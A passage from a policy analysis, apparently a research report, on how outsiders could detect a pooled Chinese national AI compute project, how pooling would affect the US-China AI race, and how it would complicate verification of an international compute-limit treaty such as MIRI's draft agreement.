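The type of chip matters even more. At Horinger's ratio, 191 MW would support about 91,000 H100e, but at the ratio of Colossus 2, which uses newer American-designed chips, it would support about 222,000. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so analysts rely on company statements and on what the owner is known to have bought. If a pool moved Nvidia chips into a Huawei building, the owner's known purchases would become an unreliable guide.

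Images taken over time show when a building starts operating. In March 2026, one of the Horinger buildings had cooling towers, but there was no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the site, so Epoch AI did not count the building as fully operational. In May, there were cars outside and some of the fans had coloured smears, a sign that they were spinning, because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI then counted the building, which roughly doubled its estimate for the campus. High-resolution images of the site are infrequent, so a building may run for weeks before anyone outside can tell.

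By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's data covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch usually knows less about a data centre's users than about its size. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps Chinese AI data centres and the organisations involved in them, which helps identify owners, but knowing who owns the chips doesn't show whose model they are training.

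### Following the chips

State carriers and local governments publish many of their tenders for servers. If there were a national project, outsiders might see several buyers ordering the same equipment for a few sites, or a sudden halt in planned tenders. They could see either sign months before the chips arrived. But a carrier building an ordinary cloud service would also order thousands of identical servers, and a local government might cancel a tender because it had run out of money.

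If Huawei redirected its chips to one buyer, other customers would learn of it when deliveries slipped. Listed companies might then warn investors in their next quarterly results. Such a warning would look much like one Alibaba has given for commercial reasons, which contains no sign of the state taking chips. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's AI cloud business grew 53% in the latest quarter, but that its chief executive said growth might slow to 30–45% until Alibaba's own chips shipped.

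Chip prices are just as ambiguous. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices too. Expensive memory explains why all four raised prices at once, although customers turned away by Huawei would also push up its rivals' prices. If Huawei delivered its Ascends late while other makers delivered on time, that would be better evidence that the state had diverted Huawei's output.

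Import records show how much hardware enters China but seldom who ends up using it. They would reveal a project that bought large numbers of chips or memory abroad, usually within a month or two, but they would not show chips being moved from ByteDance to a state laboratory. A jump in imports could also just mean that Beijing had cleared the H200 orders that Chinese companies placed long ago.

### Shortages, prices and late models

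Cloud customers might notice a large diversion of computing power within days. A project would want big clusters of good chips first, so companies renting thousands of Nvidia chips would lose capacity before those renting a few weak ones. The gap between rental prices for the two kinds of chip should therefore widen. Outsiders may soon find this easier to check. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that the market data firm SMM launched an index of rental prices for different chip models in November.

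Ordinary demand has already produced most of these effects. A Tencent cloud executive told the same conference that demand for compute was growing three times as fast as supply. Zhou reported in Economic Daily in September that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had raised cloud prices, some by more than 30%, and that DeepSeek had changed its prices for model access in August. Experts quoted in the article attributed the changes to fast-growing use of AI and shortages of chips and memory.

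Outsiders may learn more from how a cloud company raises its prices than from the size of the increase. Kingsoft Cloud raised its AI computing prices by 15% to 50% in July, but it gave a month's notice and left existing orders unchanged until the next billing period, according to 钛媒体's *金山云：AI算力相关产品服务上调约15%-50%* (2026). A company that had just lost half its chips to a national project could hardly have offered those terms. Several cloud companies breaking contracts in the same week would be a much stronger sign of pooling.

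In early 2027, even a jump in chip rental prices in China could have a cause other than a national project. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get licences under the new American rule on rented chips. If many don't get them, Chinese companies will move their computing back to China at the same time, which could push up prices.

Outsiders would take longer to notice delayed models, because developers finish most of a model's training months before they release it. One late model would be weak evidence, since training runs fail and companies change their plans. If Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot all postponed their next models without explanation, a shared cause would be likely, but it could be a chip shortage or a new government review rather than a pooled project.

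### Leaders, money and people

A project of this size would need someone with authority over ministries and rival companies. A new party commission for AI would be an obvious sign, but the leadership could instead use the Central Science and Technology Commission, most of whose major projects were still unannounced in mid-2024. The government's EUV lithography project had a working prototype before journalists reported on it. A pool would be harder to keep quiet than that project was, because it would take computing power from millions of cloud users.

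The new institution of 2026 most suggestive of pooling is China National Data Group, a state-owned company inaugurated on 20 October. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) lists its founders as the State Council, the Xiong'an New Area near Beijing, the three state telecom carriers and the two main electricity grid companies. Ding Xuexiang, who heads the science commission, unveiled its plaque. Its chairman used to run China Unicom, and its general manager was deputy head of the National Data Administration, which coordinates the national computing network.

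These are many of the organisations that could supply a pool with buildings, power and network links. But the group's stated job is to develop and use data resources, and none of the leading private AI labs is among its founders. The group would be much more significant if an order gave it control of other companies' chips.

Joint budgets could show up in company accounts within a quarter or two, as the companies spent less on chips and a state body bought more. At present the companies mostly pay for their own expansion. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). The reported state plan for AI data centres would average 400 billion yuan a year, so state spending could rise greatly without any pooling. Payments from several rival labs into one training budget would be stronger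 evidence of a pooled project.

Outsiders could learn within weeks that senior researchers had moved, since former colleagues talk and new papers list new employers. Chinese labs already poach one another's staff, so where researchers go matters more than how many leave. If the heads of pretraining at three rival labs all joined the same state institute, commercial competition would be an unlikely explanation.

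Outsiders would need perhaps half a year to notice a fall in published research, because papers often appear long after the work is done. Companies also publish less when they think a method gives them an advantage. As late as July, China Telecom and Huawei published their test of training across distant data centres, the kind of work the state would have reason to hide if it were secretly pooling computing power.

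Open-weight releases are quicker to check. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, presented one such release, Moonshot's Kimi K3, as an achievement for China. A sudden end to these releases could be a sign of a secret project, but it could also result from stricter export controls or from companies deciding to charge for their best models.

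Travel limits are a poor indicator of a pooled project because Beijing has another strong reason for them. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) describes the limits on executives and their families as a way to stop know-how reaching the United States, and ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) links the new exit bans to the same fear. A government might impose such limits whether it was planning a merger or wanted its best researchers to stay at separate companies.

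### How far should a sign change the estimate?

An observer can weigh these signs with Bayes' theorem. They convert their initial probability that the project exists to odds, then multiply the odds by the sign's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is if the project exists than if it doesn't.

Suppose the starting probability that a pooled project is under way is 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. This and the other numbers below are illustrative. An observer learns that the main cloud companies have suddenly run short of chips. If the chance of this is 80% with a project and 20% without one, the likelihood ratio is 4:

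(5 ÷ 95) × 4 ≈ 0.21

Odds of 0.21 mean a probability of 0.21 ÷ 1.21, or about 17%. The shortage deserves attention, but there is still probably no project.

Suppose that prices also rise and several labs delay their models. If each of these signs also had a ratio of 4 and all the signs were independent, the combined ratio would be 64 and the probability would reach 77%. But a shortage makes higher prices and delays likely whatever its cause, so the observer has to estimate the ratio for each new sign given the earlier ones.

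| Sign | Chance with a project | Chance without one | Ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden chip shortage | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| Higher prices, given the shortage | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 20% |
| Several delayed models, given both | 60% | 30% | 2 | 34% |

The price rise adds almost no evidence because nearly any shortage would cause one. The delays add more, since labs can often protect their most important training runs during an ordinary shortage. Even so, the final probability is 34%, less than half of what an observer would get by treating the signs as independent.

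### The signs in December 2026

| Sign | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very large new campuses | Ambiguous | Several are growing, but under separate owners |
| Fast links between sites | Present | Part of the public computing network |
| Chips redirected to one buyer | Absent | No public report; Huawei still supplies hundreds of customers |
| Jump in imports for one buyer | Ambiguous | Public records rarely identify the final user |
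| Cloud shortage and higher prices | Present | Rising demand and costly memory |
| Several labs delaying models together | Absent | MiniMax released M4 in December |
| New leading body | Ambiguous | China National Data Group has a different stated job |
| Joint training budget | Absent | Companies still raise and spend their own money |
| Senior researchers moving to one project | Absent | No public report |
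| Fewer papers | Ambiguous | Some relevant work still appears |
| End of open-weight releases | Absent | DeepSeek and MiniMax received permission in October |
| Travel limits | Present | Fear of losing technology |

The signs present so far are weak evidence of a project. In the example, the shortage had a likelihood ratio of 4 because it was sudden and unexplained. The real shortage has well-documented causes, so it might have been 90% likely without a project. In that case, its ratio would be at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, which would raise a 5% estimate that a project exists to only 5.5%.

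The absence of expected signs makes a project less likely. We might have a 90% chance of seeing the leading labs release models and raise money separately if there were no project, and a 30% chance if there were one. Seeing them do so would then lower the estimated probability of a project from 5% to 1.7%. That reduction may be too large, because models released in December were mostly trained before the autumn, and a project that began in November might not have interrupted them yet. If the 30% were 60%, the estimate would fall only to 3.4%. The absence of public reports is weaker evidence than continued releases, because some activity could be concealed.

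### What governments might see

Public observers can see buildings, prices and how companies behave, but they can't directly see what chips are computing, what orders officials give companies, or what data passes between sites. Those facts would best distinguish a shared training run from ten data centres busy with separate work.

Foreign governments might learn some details of a pooled project from human sources or intercepted communications. Their satellites may also photograph sites more often and measure heat more precisely than commercial ones. Once data centres apply for licences under the rule on rented chips, the US government should also be able to see how much foreign capacity Chinese companies use. If several rival companies gave up that capacity while their shortage of computing power at home got worse, American officials would have reason to look for a common cause before one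 appeared in public data.

Even governments could misread what they find. The national computing network already needs a list of every chip in China for ordinary scheduling, so such a list would not by itself show that Beijing was preparing to take the chips over. Without formal inspection, the best evidence would probably be an order naming the training run and the chips that companies had to hand over.

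## What would a pooled project do to the race with the United States?

In 2026 the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones. Pooling might halve that gap for one generation of models. It would also give Washington a reason to respond, and American companies have several times as many chips.

### How large is the gap?

A gap in months can mean how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, or how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. The second can only be a forecast.

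CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. It found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at only four months. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

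Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have almost caught up with the US frontier in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) shows how much the gap depends on the test. K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests and adjusts for how hard each one is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after that model's release.

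Estimates from the autumn are similar. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026, New York Times) reports that Western experts mostly put the US lead at about six months. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a performance gap of only about 3%, but a percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14, so six months is not unusually small.

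All these figures compare released models. American companies may be further ahead than that, because scaling01 suspects they were holding back their strongest models.

### What drives the gap?

The main cause is compute. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly called compute a core constraint.

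Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, has helped Chinese labs keep up. American companies and officials are now trying to stop it. According to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), the White House has issued a memorandum on it, both houses of Congress are working on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are coordinating their defences.

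These defences seem to be working. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but has not finished training it. Sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) partly blamed the defences for this, and said the new US rule on rented chips could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

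The gap could therefore widen in 2027 if Beijing does nothing.

### Closing the gap for one generation

A pool would provide compute but would not replace the answers of American models. The run on half of China's chips described earlier would use more than a hundred times the compute of Meituan's LongCat-2.0. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase is worth almost three years:

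ln(100) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 2.9 years

But the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. Some labs have probably done larger runs than Meituan's on chips abroad, and all of them can make up for missing compute with distillation and published methods. The extra compute would therefore gain them much less than three years. The pool's own model could plausibly cut the gap from six months to three months, though this is a guess.

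The benefit would probably not last, because American developers would keep adding chips. scaling01 forecasts that even without pooling, separate Chinese labs would reach any given American level within about nine months. Beijing would disrupt much of its industry to get one model perhaps half a year sooner.

### Would Washington start its own project?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. China had no known project of this kind at the time. Congress would fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of others.

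The government has since relied mostly on private companies. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a data-centre venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others planned to invest up to $500 billion. The closest thing to a state project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered that November. The order compares the mission with the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to connect the energy department's supercomputers and data for scientific research, and it leaves the AI companies separate. The commission's later *Two Loops* (2026) also gives less support to a matching crash programme, because it describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment.

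A Chinese pool would revive the 2024 proposal, and China would probably lose the race if both countries pooled their computing power. The five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates together used 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly seven times as much as a pool of half the chips in China. Chinese planners would have a good reason not to pool if they expected the United States to do the same.

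Washington might see no need for a pooled project of its own, since American companies already have so much compute. It responded to Chinese progress in 2026 with restrictions on distillation and rented chips, and more restrictions would also be the easiest response to a Chinese pool. New restrictions would hurt Chinese labs at first, but experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the current ones also give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

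### The case for slowing down

Some American company leaders argued for a slower pace in autumn 2026. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

A six-week delay is about a quarter of a six-month lead but half of a three-month one, so such delays would be harder to defend if a pooled project narrowed the gap. This comparison overstates how much of the lead would be lost, because delaying one company's training run does not delay all American progress by the same amount. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Critics of a pause could still make the simple argument that China had put everything into catching up and America had chosen that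 moment to wait.

A supporter of slowing down could reply that the pool was a sign of weakness, because China would have used much of its spare compute on one model while the United States kept its advantage in chips. That seems correct, but it would be hard to persuade officials who were watching the gap shrink. Volz and Metz reported low expectations for a serious agreement before Trump and Xi met in September, because both governments see the race as decisive and distrust each other.

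### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

If fewer labs compete, each might feel less pressure to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this with a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by choosing a lower safety level.

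The model also includes enmity, e. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own. At e = 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

s = μ ÷ (n × e)

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's poor safety harms it only if it wins. With eight equal teams, each has a one-in-eight chance of winning, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

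Information increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risk to compensate. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader wins but must stay fast enough to discourage the runner-up. The leader's safety level is Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead in capability, again capped at 1.

Suppose three American and five Chinese labs are racing, and the Chinese labs merge, leaving four teams. The table gives the average chance of disaster with μ = 1. Only the differences between the figures matter, since nobody can measure these quantities for real labs.

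| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 69% | 77% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 38% | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 69% | 76% | 75% |

Merging Chinese labs into one project makes the race much safer if enmity stays the same, but doubling enmity cancels almost all of the benefit. A state project might well raise enmity, because an American lab would probably fear losing to the Chinese government more than losing to Moonshot.

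Several of the model's assumptions don't fit this case. It draws every team's capability from the same range, but according to Epoch AI's index, every frontier AI model since 2023 has come from the United States. In the model, when teams know each other's capabilities, how safely the leader acts depends only on its lead over the runner-up, which is currently another American lab. Merging the Chinese labs would therefore change nothing unless the merged lab passed that runner-up. In that case, the merger would shorten the leader's lead and make the race more dangerous.

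In the model, every pair of teams also has the same enmity, and safety work always slows a team down. In practice, a lab short of chips may skimp on safety tests simply because it can't spare the compute. Chinese researchers made this point to Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin, who found that their labs mostly treat safety as compliance with government rules. A merged lab could run more tests. But its regulator would also be its sponsor, and might be reluctant to delay a project the leadership had ordered.

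### When a project is only suspected

American companies and officials would respond to what they believed about China, whether or not it was true. In the model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.1, it will choose 0.2, even though its rival has done nothing.

Governments may also act on a small probability. If an American official thought that coming second would be 20 times as bad as running an unnecessary crash programme, any chance above 5% that the Chinese project existed would justify starting one. This assumes that an American project would keep the United States from coming second, which is far from certain.

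The United States began the original Manhattan Project partly because it feared a German bomb. The German army had given up by 1942 on building one during the war, but American investigators found good evidence of this only in late 1944. By then the American project was far advanced, and it continued.

Beliefs about the size of America's AI lead can change quickly, as they did after Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and that this lead might have collapsed. Later tests found a gap of several months, but a government that had already reacted might not reverse its decision.

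Secrecy would make such mistakes more likely. Harithas, writing for CSIS, expected China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, perhaps by hiding large computing clusters at aluminium smelters, which already use a lot of electricity. He thought the United States might discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. Officials who accept this will not be much reassured if they find no evidence of a pool. China could then face the restrictions and the American crash programme that a pool would provoke, even if it had never built one.

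### Is there a finishing line?

All of this assumes that being first matters a great deal. Rhodium Group criticises the belief that the United States can "lock in" an advantage through chips, cloud computing and frontier models. It argues that China is competing differently, by spreading cheap models through its economy and combining them with its strengths in robots, wireless networks and manufacturing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise finds that China's national AI programmes aim mainly to use AI in industry and public services.

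Chinese labs are still pursuing frontier AI. Z.ai's founder told employees in July that the company remained committed to AGI. But Graylin reports that Chinese labs usually use the term to mean AI "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several. On this view, a lead of a few months is useful but temporary, and hardly worth the chips that a pool would take from other uses.

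An intelligence explosion could still give the race a finishing line. Rhodium Group acknowledges that frontier labs already use their models to speed up work on the next ones. If models' contributions became the main source of progress, the number of chips available for research would matter even more, which would favour the American companies.

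## Would a pooled project make an international compute agreement easier or harder?

A pool would probably make a compute agreement easier to negotiate and check, because one organisation would be responsible for many of China's best chips. It would also make the agreement easier to abandon, since sites that had already trained one model together could probably do so again within weeks.

### What an agreement could limit

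The simplest limit is on the number of chips at one site. Large data centres are hard to hide, so foreign governments could check much of this without entering the building.

A limit on the computation used in each training run would restrict capability more directly, because models trained with more compute have mostly been more capable. But satellite images don't show how much computation a site performs, so inspectors would need access to the site and its records.

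A limit on a country's total compute would make it pointless to move chips from one site to another. It would also require counting every chip and deciding which country's total it belongs to. Chinese companies rent about a million H100 equivalents abroad, much of it in Malaysia, and a treaty could assign those chips to the country where they are located or to the country of the companies using them.

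The two governments would also have to agree on how large each country's total could be. Five American developers used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, over three times what Zakaria counted in all of China. Equal totals might force American companies to switch off most of their chips, while a freeze at current levels would make the American lead permanent.

### Two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction.

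The draft agreement in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge and give each a veto. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

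Training Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about ten times as much computing as the draft would allow, and a run on half of China's chips would take more than a thousand times the limit. Under the draft, China could keep a pool of chips to run existing models, but it could not train a new frontier model on them. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so after three years a run at the limit could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing at the start.

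The draft requires countries to put every cluster above 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) in a declared facility so that compliance with the limits can be checked. Each country must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the operators' reported work. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Monitoring devices built into chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take another two to five years to develop.

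They consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. By that standard, foreign governments could probably locate China's 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards but would need Beijing's help to find hundreds of smaller ones.

### Ten sites that all obey the rules

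Suppose an agreement allows 50,000 H100e per site, and China has ten sites with 20,000 each. Every site passes easily, but together they have 200,000 H100e, four times the limit. At 30% utilisation, they could do as much computing as xAI used for Grok 4 in about 98 days:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30) ≈ 8.4 million seconds

A single site at the legal limit would need more than a year. The ten sites could avoid most of that delay by using the methods described earlier for training across distant sites, with some loss of speed.

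*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this kind of evasion "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run into smaller pieces so that no piece attracts attention. Several rules could address it.

| Rule | Effect on the ten sites | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per site | All pass | The size of each site |
| Linked sites count as one | Over the limit | Network equipment and traffic at every site |
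| Limit per training run | Over the limit if the run is too large | Records of the work at all ten sites |
| Limit per owner or operator | Over the limit if one body controls them | Contracts and government orders |
| National total | Depends on China's other chips | A complete count, including hidden chips |

The MIRI draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together on a task. The bandwidth test makes sense for finding small, undeclared clusters. It would work badly with a limit of 50,000 H100e, because large commercial data centres need fast connections to serve ordinary customers. A treaty that used it could treat most of the data centres in China as one site.

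Raising the bandwidth threshold would let low-communication training through. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. If the ten sites did the same with a trillion-parameter model, each would send about 3.6 terabytes per exchange at 16 bits, or a quarter of that with 4-bit compression. The average traffic from each site would be:

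3.6 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 4 ÷ 2,280 seconds ≈ 3.2 Gbit/s

The traffic between the sites could easily pass for ordinary business traffic. The sites would train separately for almost 400 steps between exchanges, compared with 24 in Google DeepMind's tests, so the model might be worse. But inspectors could not assume that a slow connection ruled out the sites training one model together.

Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data each site sends and which addresses it communicates with, though they warn that operators could disguise their traffic. Rerunning samples of the work seems more reliable, because in a shared run each site regularly receives changes to the model that its own data couldn't have produced. Inspectors who repeated part of the calculation should notice those changes. But they would need access to the data and saved copies of the model at every site, which is a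 lot for a government to give its main rival.

Counting a national total avoids the question of links between sites, but the count is too uncertain. Estimates of the compute inside China range from 1.15 million to 3.0 million H100e, a gap nine times the size of the ten-site pool.

In 2025 Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reported that two compute researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, thought fears about decentralized training were overstated, because only about a dozen companies had enough chips for a frontier run and connecting many small sites would take conspicuous new fibre. The fibre argument is weaker in China, where the state carriers already connect the main computing hubs. If Beijing pooled the chips, though, the argument about the small number of owners would be stronger.

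### How a pool would help

If China's AI companies stayed separate, Beijing would have to make every lab obey an agreed limit, and Washington would have to trust that Beijing had done so. A pooled project would have one management, probably a few dozen large sites, and most of the researchers capable of carrying out a frontier training run. Inspectors could concentrate on that project, and the other labs might not have enough chips left to break the limit.

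The project would also have someone who could switch it off. Kryś and colleagues distinguish runs that one organisation coordinates across several sites from runs in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. A state pool would be of the first kind, so an agreement could name the body responsible for stopping it.

China already keeps some of the records that an agreement would require. The national computing network's register covered 59% of the country's AI compute in August 2026. The missing 41% is about a million H100e, five times the pool in the example, and the register would need serial numbers and details of connections to meet the MIRI standard. But the government already collects capacity data from every province, so it has a much better chance of meeting a 120-day deadline than if it were starting from nothing.

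All this assumes that Beijing wants to comply. A government can punish a private lab that breaks a rule, but a government that runs the lab would be policing itself. Scher and colleagues admit that declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own count. They would add intelligence gathering, whistleblower protection and inspections at short notice.

### Secrecy and chips of disputed origin

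The armed forces would probably want to use a national model, and Beijing might then classify the sites as military. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, which may be necessary for military and intelligence agencies to accept the agreement. But Scher and colleagues say that large sites once used for frontier training might need closer monitoring. A pooled project's main sites would fit both descriptions, so the two governments would have to decide which rule applied.

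Declaring the chips could be just as awkward. Zakaria estimates that smugglers brought 452,000 H100e into China, and a list of serial numbers would help American prosecutors trace those chips. Many Huawei chips are also of disputed origin, because of the dies that TSMC made for a proxy company. If all the Ascends in Zakaria's count contain such dies, chips that were smuggled or are of disputed origin make up over 60% of the compute inside China.

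Beijing would therefore be reluctant to submit an honest register unless Washington promised not to use it for prosecutions or new sanctions. An amnesty for declared chips would solve this, and it seems worth granting to learn where the chips are. But it would also reward smuggling, and members of Congress who want stricter export controls would probably oppose it.

### How quickly could the sites reconnect?

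Arms-control specialists worry about breakout, in which a country leaves an agreement and builds what it banned before anyone can stop it. A pool could considerably shorten the time this takes. The estimates below are for the ten sites in the example and use the engineering evidence from earlier sections. They are rough, especially the first.

| Situation when China leaves | Delay before training | Delay plus 98-day run |
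|---|---|---|
| Sites have trained a model together before | 1–3 weeks | 3.5–4 months |
| Same make of chip and existing fibre, but no shared run before | 3–6 months | 6–9 months |
| Several makes of chip that need new software | Up to a year | About 15 months |

In the first case, the operators already have working software and know which connections cause trouble. Copying the model to each site would take only minutes, and the operators would spend most of the time moving customers' work elsewhere, replacing faulty chips and running tests. In the second case, they might have to order optical equipment and learn to work together, since Chinese engineers have set up nearly all their multi-site tests by hand.

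An agreement could lengthen the delay by requiring the sites to remove the optical equipment and use slow connections between chips, but the experience of having already run a pool would be harder to remove. The MIRI draft would restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities, but Google DeepMind has already published one of the best of these methods. An agreement reached before a pool had trained its first model would therefore give other countries much more warning than one reached afterwards.

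Several months is still enough time to respond. Scher and colleagues argue that chips in known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Ten declared sites might be less dangerous than fifty undeclared ones, even if the ten could reconnect faster.

The ten sites could reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours, so there would be almost no warning before a violation. But Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models trained with current methods to be dangerous, so the other side might still act before a more dangerous run finished.

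### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have not reached an agreement of this kind. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes their official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 as a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

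Talks followed in September, alongside trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described them beforehand as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Fudan University had expected that using trade negotiators would shift the talks towards export controls.

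When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two sides set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two sides using different terms, "Super Intelligence" in the American statement and AI in the Chinese one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the dialogue would also cover ways of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

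Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but it is unclear what this would require. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in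 mid-December.

The military promise covers how armed forces use AI, so it would not affect a training run of any size. The incident channel could matter more for a pool if the two sides agreed to use it for questions as well as emergencies. Washington could then ask about a sudden chip shortage in China before assuming it was a sign of a threat.

More ambitious talks would need officials who can do the technical work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, without agencies able to test models and define thresholds, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

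### What China proposes instead

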